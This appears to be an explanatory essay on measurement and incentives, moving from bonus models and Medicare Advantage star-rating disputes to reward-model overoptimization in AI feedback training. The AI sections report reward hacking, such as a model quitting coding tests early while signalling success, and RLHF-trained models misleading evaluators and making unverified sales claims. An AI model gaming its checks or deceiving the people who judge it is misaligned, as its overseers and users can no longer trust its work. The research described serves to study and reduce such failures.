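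## Is it better to improve a measure or to rely on it less?

An institution can choose how much a score should count, from tying pay fully to it to ignoring it, as Ryerson had to do in tenure cases. Economists have worked out roughly how to make that choice. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis in 1991, and George Baker showed in papers from 1992 and 2002 how the answer depends on the quality of the measure.

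### How strong should the incentive be?

Suppose a ward manager can put effort into talking to patients and into controlling infections. Her hospital values each unit of the first at 0.8 and each unit of the second at 0.6. Patients notice only the talking, so each unit of it raises the satisfaction score by 1, while infection control doesn't raise the score at all. Write her efforts as a list e, their values as f = (0.8, 0.6), and their effects on the score as g = (1, 0). Then

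value to the hospital = f·e

satisfaction score = g·e

cost of effort = |e|²/2

where f·e means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The squared cost means that each extra unit of effort is harder than the last.

If the hospital pays her b for each point of the score, she gains b(g·e) − |e|²/2, which is highest when e = bg. So she puts b units of effort into talking and none into infection control. The surplus, meaning the value of her work minus the cost of her effort, is

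b(f·g) − b²/2 = b cos θ − b²/2

where θ is the angle between f and g. Both lists have length 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so f·g equals cos θ. It is 1 if effort raises the score exactly as it raises value, and 0 if raising the score adds nothing of value.

The surplus is highest when b = cos θ, where it equals cos²θ/2. With a perfect measure it would be 1/2, so the best choice of b achieves a fraction cos²θ of the maximum. Full-strength pay (b = 1), which would be optimal if the score measured value perfectly, achieves a fraction 2 cos θ − 1.

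| cos θ | Full-strength pay | Best-tuned pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.2 | −60% | 4% |

The second row shows the ward manager's case. With full-strength pay, she does one unit of talking. Its value is 0.8 and the burden of the effort is 0.5, so the surplus is 0.3 out of a possible 0.5. In the last row, full-strength pay does harm because the burden of the effort exceeds its value.

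Weakening the incentive helps little when the measure is good (4 percentage points at 0.8) and a lot when it is bad (64 points at 0.2). But even the best pay achieves very little with a bad measure. Weakening the incentive prevents harm, but only a better measure raises the most the hospital can achieve, which goes from 25 to 64 percent if the measure improves from 0.5 to 0.8. To reach 64 percent, the hospital also has to strengthen the incentive again, because it gets only 55 percent if it leaves b at 0.5.

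The value of cos θ depends on what a teacher does to raise her score, so it can't be estimated from the correlations between student ratings and exam results (somewhere between 0.1 and 0.45), which compare different teachers. A gifted lecturer may have both high ratings and good results, while a colleague who wants higher ratings drops the hard topics. To estimate cos θ, a university would have to change the incentive and measure the effect on learning, which few have tried.

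### What the simple case leaves out

The model assumes that the manager does nothing she isn't paid for, that effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, and that the hospital knows f and g. Holmström and Milgrom also considered employees who would do some good work without a bonus and whose tasks compete for their attention. In one of their examples, teachers paid for pupils' test scores might neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

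Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week whatever her pay. Her pupils' benefit is proportional to the hours she spends on tested skills multiplied by the hours she spends on everything else. Without a bonus, she divides her time evenly, and the benefit is 20 × 20 = 400. If a bonus for test scores leads her to shift 10 hours to tested skills, the benefit falls to 30 × 10 = 300. Any bonus that shifts her hours reduces the benefit, so the best bonus is zero.

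The best rate of pay is also lower when ratings are easy to game. Suppose a lecturer's rating rises by 0.8 for each unit of real teaching and by 0.6 for each unit of coaching students to give high marks, and only the teaching has value. If both take the same effort, cos θ is 0.8 and the best rate of pay achieves 64 percent of the possible gain, as before. If coaching takes a quarter as much effort as teaching, the best rate falls from 0.8 to about 0.38, and the gain falls to 31 percent. A university that kept the rate at 0.8 would be slightly worse off than if it paid nothing for ratings.

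If survey rules made coaching impossible, the university could safely raise the rate to 1.25 and achieve the full 100 percent. No real rules work that well, but rules that make gaming harder also allow stronger incentives.

Chance errors in the score matter because most employees dislike risky pay, and an employer has to compensate them for it. The best rate becomes

b = cos θ / (1 + rσ²)

where r is how strongly the employee dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the error. If rσ² is 1 and cos θ is 0.8, the best rate is 0.4 and the gain is 32 percent. The car saleswoman whose bonus depended on seven surveys a month faced a lot of this kind of risk. With more surveys the gain would climb back toward 64 percent, but it couldn't go any higher, because a larger sample doesn't change θ.

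### Which remedy for which fault?

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who work on AI safety, distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Each calls for different remedies:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck or other irrelevant influences | A small hospital tops a ranking on 25 surveys | More surveys, adjustment, averaging with other measures |
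| Extremal | The score tracks the goal in the usual range but not beyond it | More pain relief helps patients until the doses become dangerous | A ceiling on what the institution rewards |
| Causal | Score and goal go together, but raising the score doesn't advance the goal | Well-run hospitals get more replies to surveys, but chasing replies doesn't improve care | Measuring the outcome itself |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the score | A dealer writes down a wrong address for an unhappy buyer | Survey rules, outside judges, weaker rewards |

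Weaker rewards also reduce the harm from extremal and causal effects, because people don't push the score as far. They don't help with regressional effects, since a score that is high by luck misleads patients choosing a hospital even if nobody's pay depends on it. A ceiling on payments, like the one English GPs had for quick appointments, limits extremal effects.

The kinds of distortion can overlap. A lecturer who drops the hardest third of her course is exploiting the score and also breaking whatever link it had with learning.

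### Medicare's changing weights

Medicare Advantage plan ratings are a rare case in which a regulator first relied more on satisfaction and then less. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people who would otherwise use the government's own Medicare insurance. CMS rates the insurers' contracts from 1 to 5 stars, in half-star steps, by taking a weighted average of each contract's stars on up to 43 measures, from cancer screening to customer service.

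An insurer with an overall rating of 4 stars or more bids for Medicare payments against a benchmark that is 5 percent higher, according to *Plaintiff’s Motion for Expedited Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief by SCAN Health Plan, an insurer that is suing CMS. Higher-rated insurers also keep more of the difference when they bid below the benchmark. CMS may end contracts that stay below 3 stars for three years.

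CMS has changed the weight of measures of patient experience, complaints and access three times. The last column below shows their share of the total weight, calculated for the 2026 list of measures with the other measures' 2026 weights:

| Ratings for | Weight of each measure | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2020 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 2021–2022 | 2 | 36% |
| 2023–2025 | 4 | 53% |
| 2026 onward | 2 | 36% |

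At first these measures counted for more than processes such as screening (weight 1) and less than health outcomes (weight 3). CMS adopted both increases, in 2018 and 2020, because of what it described as the importance of listening to patients. It decided on the cut in 2023, saying this would better balance the different kinds of measure and bring the ratings into line with its other quality programs. These reasons are mainly about priorities, and a change in the accuracy of the measures would have been a stronger reason.

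Two invented insurers show who gained and lost. They are mirror images of each other, and the example leaves out CMS's smaller adjustments:

| | Experience, complaints and access | Everything else | Overall at weight 4 | Overall at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.70, rounded to 3.5 | 3.95, rounded to 4 |
| Birch | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.80, rounded to 4 | 3.55, rounded to 3.5 |

Lowering the weight moves the bonus from Birch, which earned it by pleasing its members, to Maple, which earns it for its clinical results, although neither insurer has changed anything.

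The cut did not ease the pressure to reach 4 stars, because the bonus for doing so stayed the same. An extra star for customer service now adds 0.026 to the overall rating, down from 0.038, while an extra star for controlling blood pressure adds 0.039, up from 0.029. In terms of the model, CMS left b alone and changed the direction of g, much as the British government did when it halved the weight of the NSS in the TEF.

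The other measures determine whether the new direction is closer to what patients need, and some of those are proxies too. CMS uses filled prescriptions to measure whether members take their medicines, so an insurer can raise its score by mailing refills to people who never take the pills.

### Did members' experience change?

The overall results barely changed when the weight fell. According to CMS's *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2025), 40 percent of contracts that include drug coverage earned at least 4 stars for 2026, compared with 41 percent for 2025. The average rating, weighted by enrollment, rose from 3.95 to 3.98. These figures don't show how many insurers changed places, as Maple and Birch did.

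The earlier increase in the weight to 4 coincided with a fall in the share of contracts with at least 4 stars, from about 68 percent in 2022 to 51 percent in 2023. CMS was also ending pandemic allowances that had raised many ratings, so the fall can't be attributed to the new weight.

Across the six member survey measures of health plans, such as getting needed care and customer service, the average was 3.40 stars in 2023 and 3.45 in 2026. This is no evidence that members' experience stayed the same, because CMS awards stars on these measures mostly by ranking contracts against one another, with the main cutoffs at the 15th, 30th, 60th and 80th percentiles. If every insurer's members became happier by the same amount, the average would not change. A proper comparison would need the raw survey answers.

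Even those would leave the cause uncertain, because the weights changed for every insurer at once. The data also lag behind the decisions. Most of the data for the 2026 ratings come from 2024, and the ratings affect payments in 2027. But insurers had known since April 2023 that the weight would fall, so they could have cut back on customer service before 2024.

### Ratings in court

Insurers can also raise a rating by getting a court to throw out some of the measures. On May 27, 2026, a federal judge in Georgia ruled for Clover, an insurer that had received 3.5 stars for 2026. National Law Review's *Clover Health Decision Raises Significant Questions for CMS Star Ratings Framework* describes two grounds for the ruling. The judge held that the law allows only measures from three data systems, which cover clinical care, members' health and members' experience, and she excluded ten measures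 that came from elsewhere. She excluded ten more, including five survey measures of members' experience, because CMS had not put them through the required public rulemaking.

The court ruled on CMS's legal powers and did not decide whether the measures were accurate. Clover had asked for 4 stars and got 4.5 after the recalculation, according to Mondaq's *Oh, My Stars! A Federal Court (Again) Upends CMS’s Medicare Advantage Ratings*. The recalculation did not change the care its members had received. When the choice of measures can move an insurer by a full star, small differences between insurers' ratings are weak evidence of quality.

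In June, CMS also recalculated other insurers' ratings, but only on the first ground, and let them keep their old rating if the new one was lower. This left out complaints and members leaving, which CMS counts from its own records. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *CMS recalculates Medicare Advantage stars after Clover lawsuit loss* that it made little difference on average. The share of contracts with at least 4 stars for 2026 rose from 40 to 44 percent, according to the revised figures in CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026). For 2027 it was 37 percent.

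Other insurers wanted the treatment Clover had received. Elevance told a court that CMS had cost it $115 million by using a different method for Clover than for Clover's competitors (Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Elevance sues CMS after Medicare Advantage stars recalculation*). SCAN wants CMS to drop the second ten measures too, which it says would raise its rating from 4 stars to 4.5 and bring in about $125 million.

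SCAN Health Plan also quotes Congress's Medicare advisers, who found measures in the program "weakly correlated with health outcomes." That is a serious criticism, but SCAN is asking the court to remove the measures that lower its own rating, and those are not necessarily the least accurate.

CMS appealed the Clover ruling in July (Halleman, 2026, *CMS appeals Clover MA stars lawsuit*). That month it won a different case, when an appeals court in Washington upheld its refusal to discard certain unfavorable surveys for another insurer's plans (Briseño, 2026, *DC Circ. Affirms Ratings For Alignment Medicare Plans*).

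The 2027 ratings, published in October 2026, brought more lawsuits. CVS claims they will cost it more than $2 billion in 2028 (Clough, 2026, *CVS Says Faulty Medicare Advantage Ratings Will Cost It $2B*). UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, is challenging 26 measures, according to Boursorama's *UnitedHealth intente un procès contre le gouvernement américain*, a translated Reuters report. The same report says UnitedHealth believes correct ratings for 45 of its contracts would be half a star to one and a half stars higher. UA.News' *UnitedHealth challenges lowered Medicare Advantage ratings* cites a count of at least 15 suits over the 2027 ratings. Healthcare Dive's *Tracking Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuits* (2026) was still following the litigation in December.

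The half-star steps make these lawsuits more attractive. By SCAN's figures, the next half star is worth almost $290 for each of its roughly 435,000 members, so an insurer just below a threshold has a strong reason to contest even a minor measure. If payments rose gradually with the unrounded average, insurers would gain much less from contesting most measures. Ensing's advice to car makers about graduated bonuses would apply here too.

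### Do weaker incentives mean less real effort?

Employers have good reason to worry about this, because in the model the ward manager talks to patients less when the hospital pays her less for it, and the hospital can easily cut the rate too far. With cos θ at 0.8, cutting the rate from 1 to 0.8 raises the gain from 60 to 64 percent, but cutting it to 0.4 lowers the gain to 48 percent. Any rate below 0.6 is worse than a rate of 1. With cos θ at 0.5, every positive rate below 1 is better than a rate of 1. The case for relying less on a score therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that the score is bad.

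Real effort can suffer, as thyroid testing did when England's health service stopped paying GPs for it, but an employer can protect it in other ways. Many nurses and teachers would work hard without a bonus, which makes weak incentives less costly than the simple model implies. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing jobs so that tasks that are easy to measure don't compete with tasks that are hard to measure. A call center could pay one group of agents partly by results for routine calls and give another group a fixed salary to deal with complicated complaints. (AI developers face a similar choice between improving the human ratings they train on and limiting how hard a model optimizes for them.)

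CMS is about to test the objection on a large scale. Its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (April 2026) removes 11 measures from the star ratings. Those due to go by the 2029 ratings include complaints, members leaving, customer service and members' rating of their care. If CMS changes nothing else, measures of experience, complaints and access will then make up a little under a fifth of the total weight.

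CMS argues that insurers do so well on most of the 11 measures, and differ so little, that the measures no longer help anyone choose a plan. But insurers may be doing well partly because the measures count toward their ratings. PQA's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026), a summary from an organization that develops measures of medication use, reports that some commenters feared the gains would be lost. Others suggested raising the cutoffs or penalizing insurers whose performance slipped. An expert panel had advised CMS to keep as many measures as possible, so that no single one could decide a rating.

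The rule shortens the list of measures without reducing the money at stake. It also drops a planned reward for good results with low-income and disabled members and keeps an older, more generous bonus for consistently high ratings. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul*, reports that insurers will receive more than $18 billion extra over ten years. They will have less reason to answer the phone well, but at least as much reason to raise their scores on the remaining measures.

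CMS will keep publishing results on the removed measures separately from the star ratings, as it did at first with patients' answers about pain. If complaints rise once they no longer count toward the ratings, that will suggest, but not prove, that the payments had been keeping them low.

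## Which better measures have counterparts in AI feedback training?

Developers of AI chatbots train them on something much like a satisfaction score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the standard version, described in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two answers with scores r₁ and r₂ have the following relationship:

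chance that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of 1 point therefore means a 73 percent chance of winning. The chatbot then answers new questions, the reward model scores its answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

A chatbot responds to a reward model more thoroughly than most employees respond to a bonus. A nurse may never notice that a certain phrase earns better ratings, but the algorithm reinforces any habit that raises the score, even one nobody intended. A remedy therefore needs a harder test than most hospital surveys get. Researchers can check the improved measure on a fixed set of answers, which is a static test. The harder option is a test under optimization, in which they train a chatbot on the measure and then judge the chatbot by other means.

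### Correcting for length and style

Longer answers often win comparisons whether or not they are better. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with a reference chatbot's, developers could raise their results by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a method that resembles the University of Washington's adjustment of student ratings. A regression predicts the judge's choice from the question, the chatbot and the difference in length, and the corrected result is the share of comparisons the chatbot would win if lengths were equal.

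According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs it, also offers rankings corrected for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text.

The calculation works the same way as the human one, but a developer can choose how long a chatbot's answers are, while a hospital doesn't choose its patients' ages. Length is more like expected grades, and correcting for it is open to the objection that Marsh and Roche raised about grades, since some long answers win because they contain more useful information.

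Correcting a leaderboard only changes the ranking of finished chatbots, while correcting a reward model changes what chatbots learn. ODIN, an early method described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), splits the score into a part for quality and a part for length, and drops the length part during training. *SteerRM* (2026) instead suppresses features inside the reward model that respond to formatting. In a static test of six reward models, this raised accuracy on a benchmark's hardest cases by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

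Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a length correction under optimization. They trained a small language model with a reward that fell by up to 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. They ran the training four times at each setting, with these average results:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
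| Confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had neither side effect. This is probably because a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident-sounding answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed both side effects.

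Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Suppose a reward model overrates length and confidence, and a correction removes its preference for length. One chatbot trained on the corrected score may become more accurate, while another that started with different habits may become more boastful. The test gives the same result for both because neither chatbot wrote the answers in it.

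Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, in which other biases grow as the corrected one shrinks. Twelve had improved the trained models, but nobody had properly checked them for this problem. They recommend training at least two different models on a corrected reward, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases related to all three of these traits in five current reward models.

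### Checklists instead of overall impressions

HCAHPS asks patients about particular events, and AI developers can likewise ask a judge about particular features of an answer. They give an AI judge a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to one question should contain or avoid. In its simplest form

reward = total weight of the items satisfied / total weight of all items

Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain. The chatbot tells her to call an ambulance (essential, weight 1.0), avoids false reassurance (a pitfall, 0.9) and is polite (optional, 0.3), but fails to ask about other symptoms (important, 0.7). Its reward is 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

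Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used these weights in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). In one experiment they trained a model on about 3,500 medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, graded with rubrics that doctors had written. The model scored 23.9 percent when the judge in training rated answers from 1 to 10 without a reference answer, and 31.7 percent when the judge could see one. It scored 35.9 percent when the judge used rubrics that an AI model had written from reference answers, and 34.8 percent with the doctors' rubrics. The judge did best when it read the whole rubric and then gave a single score, which avoids having to choose exact weights.

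GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the medical test, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. But rubrics also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, which have fixed right answers, by up to 7 percent compared with simple ratings.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, created checklists for 130,000 user requests. Training a model on them improved its results on all five benchmarks tested, while training on two leading reward models improved some results and worsened others. However, one of the reward models did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval. In early trials, models sometimes described the answer they were supposed to write instead of writing it, so Viswanathan and colleagues added an item to every checklist requiring the answer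 to address the request directly. Their optimization was fairly gentle, because the model learned from fixed pairs of answers and never received scores for new ones.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied more pressure. They trained models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge. At regular intervals, they took the rubric items that the training judge had just started to mark as satisfied, and had three leading AI models check them. The table shows the weighted share of these items that all three rejected:

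| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, most of the later apparent progress in medicine was false. The judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, or gave credit for a claim that wasn't in the answer. On an outside medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

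Using a strong judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. The three leading models preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9 percent for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

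These results come from one training run per setting, and all the judges were AI models, which may miss the same things. Still, rubrics do correspond to experience items, and they share the weakness of covering only what someone thought to ask. Researchers are already working on fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so a model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics before training begins.

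### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with a program that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. These "verifiable rewards" are a true counterpart to testing students instead of surveying them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used them in 2025 to train R1-Zero, whose accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

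Verifiable rewards avoid the small samples that make value-added scores unreliable for individual professors, because a developer can test a model on thousands of problems at little cost.

But teaching to the test becomes easier. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to pass coding tests without solving the problems. It sometimes made the program quit early while signaling success, and sometimes triggered an instruction to skip the test. In a simpler example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a program that checked whether a translation was in Spanish gave full marks to a jumble of Spanish and other fragments, while an AI judge gave it zero.

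A higher score also doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research in which models improved substantially even with rewards unrelated to correctness, perhaps because training brought out abilities they already had. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks for a lucky guess. Such a program can't grade advice on a career or a bereavement, because there is no answer key.

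### Graders who know more

Developers can also hire better-qualified people to judge answers, much as universities have colleagues evaluate teaching. Wen and colleagues (2024) strengthened the case for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, then had ordinary evaluators judge the answers under time limits. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programs.

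The trained models wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some partly wrong programs still passed every test the evaluators wrote. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an AI shopping assistant. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of its answers got the top satisfaction rating, but it made more unverified claims and used more vague or misleading language.

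AI can help graders find such errors. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in computer code. When the code contained errors that an AI model had made naturally, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. CriticGPT also reported some problems that didn't exist, but people working with it made this mistake less often than it did alone.

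That was a static test, and a chatbot trained to satisfy graders who use such a tool might learn to make mistakes that the tool misses. The parallel with peer review is only partial, because a lecturer may prepare a special class for a colleague's visit, but she doesn't rehearse it thousands of times and get the colleague's score after each attempt. Unlike colleagues, though, hired graders have no friends or rivals among those they grade.

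### Showing evaluators what happened next

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that developers usually collect ratings as soon as a conversation ends, so RLHF favors whatever earns immediate approval. Universities that want a later judgment have to find their former students. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided waiting for later ratings in *RLHS* by simulating what would happen after the conversation.

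Their main test was a shop. A customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution chooses among three products whose features she can't see. The chatbot can see them, so she asks it questions and then buys a product or leaves. Liang and colleagues scored the outcome as follows:

- −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her need
- 0 if she buys nothing
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, if she buys a suitable one

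If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,000 and she pays $1,250 for another, she scores 0.8.

For each type of advice, a large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, 10,000 of which were used for training. In ordinary RLHF, it gave its preference right after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the product met the customer's need. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K resolution does well in ordinary RLHF because the customer leaves happy. The false promise doesn't help in the hindsight version, because the simulation takes the product's features from the shop's records, not the chatbot's claims.

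After training, Liang and colleagues tested the chatbots on simulated customers, and also on 200 people recruited online, half of whom used each kind of chatbot:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers' satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers' outcome | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People's rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
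| People's rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People's outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers couldn't tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought, whereas alumni ratings of teachers differ little from students' original ratings. This is probably because the shoppers learned a clear fact that bore directly on the advice, while many graduates never find out whether a particular course served them well.

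More intensive training on hindsight feedback also didn't make outcomes worse. With immediate feedback, satisfaction kept rising during training while outcomes got worse, and the more intensive of two training methods produced the worse outcome (−0.71 compared with −0.51). With hindsight feedback, the simulated outcome was 0.18 under both methods. It was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the results. The simulation could be inaccurate without encouraging the chatbot to lie, because its errors were unrelated to what the chatbot said.

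An outcome of 0.18 is still modest, since a customer who never buys anything gets 0. The shop was also an unusually easy case, with one stated need and a quick, definite result. Simulating the consequences of medical or legal advice would be far harder, and a chatbot could learn to exploit any systematic errors in the simulation. But for choices as simple as those in the shop, simulating the consequences is among the best-tested remedies, and it is a true counterpart to asking people later.

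### Careless raters and hidden scores

Survey rules protect respondents from pressure. People who rate chatbots usually have no reason to fear or please them, but their ratings can be unreliable in other ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that some raters judged inconsistently and that their inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so hiring more raters of the same kind would not cancel it out. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful.

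This shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the new verdicts are better. Raters may be inconsistent because they are careless or because the question is hard, and removing those who found it hard could discard reasonable doubts. The parallel with survey rules is loose, and the test was static.

The parallel is much closer for leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, privately test several versions of a chatbot and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win 64 percent of votes against an otherwise equal rival. LMArena replied that the simulation was flawed and that any developer could test models before release.

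A rough calculation supports part of each side's case. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of ten identical chatbots would score about 10 points too high by chance. A gain of 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the ten versions. Choosing the most popular version optimizes for votes, though it isn't cheating in itself. If voters like flattery, the company may end up releasing the version that flatters them most.

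A rule against withholding bad scores, like the one for HCAHPS, would require companies to publish the score of every version they test. Readers could then see how many versions a company tested to get a high score, though the rule would not make voters better at judging answers.

### Several signals at once

Developers can also combine rewards, as Medicare combines measures of hospitals. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged an AI judge's score with the result of a checking program whenever they had such a program. On one test, a model trained with both followed every part of an instruction 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.8 percent with the judge alone and 73.6 percent with the programs alone.

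Averaging lets a high score offset a low one, here as in hospital ratings. The worthless jumble of Spanish got 100 from the program and 0 from the judge, so an average would have given it 50 on that item. Taking the lower of the two scores would have given it 0.

According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, averaging several reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors but doesn't end it, because the models often make the same mistakes. For the same reason, three NSS scores gave the TEF's assessors little more information than one. Signals from different sources should work better, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes research in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

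Some developers set a limit instead of a weight. In a method called Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm. Training then aims to

maximize average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ a fixed limit

If average harm rises above the limit, the algorithm puts more weight on reducing harm until the average falls again. Dai and colleagues put a chatbot through three rounds of this training, and harmful answers became much rarer in their tests. The limit parallels the minimum scores that some regulators set, except that it applies to the average, so a chatbot can stay within it while occasionally giving a very harmful answer, as long as the rest are harmless enough.

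## Which ways of easing the pressure have counterparts in AI training?

Safe RLHF gives a chatbot a second target to meet. Developers can also keep the same reward but optimize for it less strongly, as an employer does by cutting a bonus. To do this, they can penalize the chatbot for moving away from its starting behavior, stop training early, or choose among fewer sample answers.

### Penalties, early stops and fewer samples

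With a penalty, training maximizes

average reward − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if they haven't changed, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 2 extra points to any answer that opens with a compliment, and the starting model opens 10 percent of its answers that way. Without a penalty, training pushes the share toward 100 percent. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, the best trade-off is 86 percent, and with a λ of 1, it is 45 percent. The mistake is still in the reward model, but the chatbot exploits it less. The penalty also limits useful habits. With a λ of 1, a useful habit worth 2 points that started at 10 percent would also stop at 45 percent.

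Early stopping ends training while the reward is still rising, before the chatbot has found the reward model's stranger mistakes. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training of the chatbot. If one answer in 1,000 gets a huge score by mistake, such an answer will turn up in only 0.4 percent of batches of 4, but in 63 percent of batches of 1,000.

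### How the true score rises and falls

The classic measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people. Its choices between pairs of answers served to train smaller reward models, and Gao and colleagues then optimized chatbots against the small ones. They could look up the large model's score, which counted as the true one, at any point. Under reinforcement learning it followed

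R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the true score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means more gain from moving a given distance, and a larger β means that the reward model's errors catch up sooner. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero at the peak, so

d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at d = exp(1.5), or 4.48:

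| d | KL divergence (d²) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 5 | 1.52 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8.96 | 80 | 1.10 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

Stopping at half the best distance achieves 85 percent of the possible gain, while going to twice the best distance achieves only 61 percent. These percentages are the same for any positive α and β, so a developer who is unsure of the best distance should stop too early rather than too late.

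Larger reward models had a lower β. If β fell to 0.35 in the example, the peak would move to 6.4 and the gain there would rise to 2.24. A better measure makes stronger pressure worthwhile, as it does in the economic model of bonuses.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the small model's score were the true score plus bell-shaped noise, each extra point of reward would still bring, on average, a fraction of a point of true improvement, equal to the score's reliability. The true score would rise more slowly than the reward, but it would never fall.

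Gao and colleagues also found that a divergence penalty had the same effect as early stopping. The true score depended only on how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, not on whether the penalty or the end of training had stopped it. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### Tests on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) repeated the exercise with a stand-in for people that was more than ten times as large. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new questions. The best true score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

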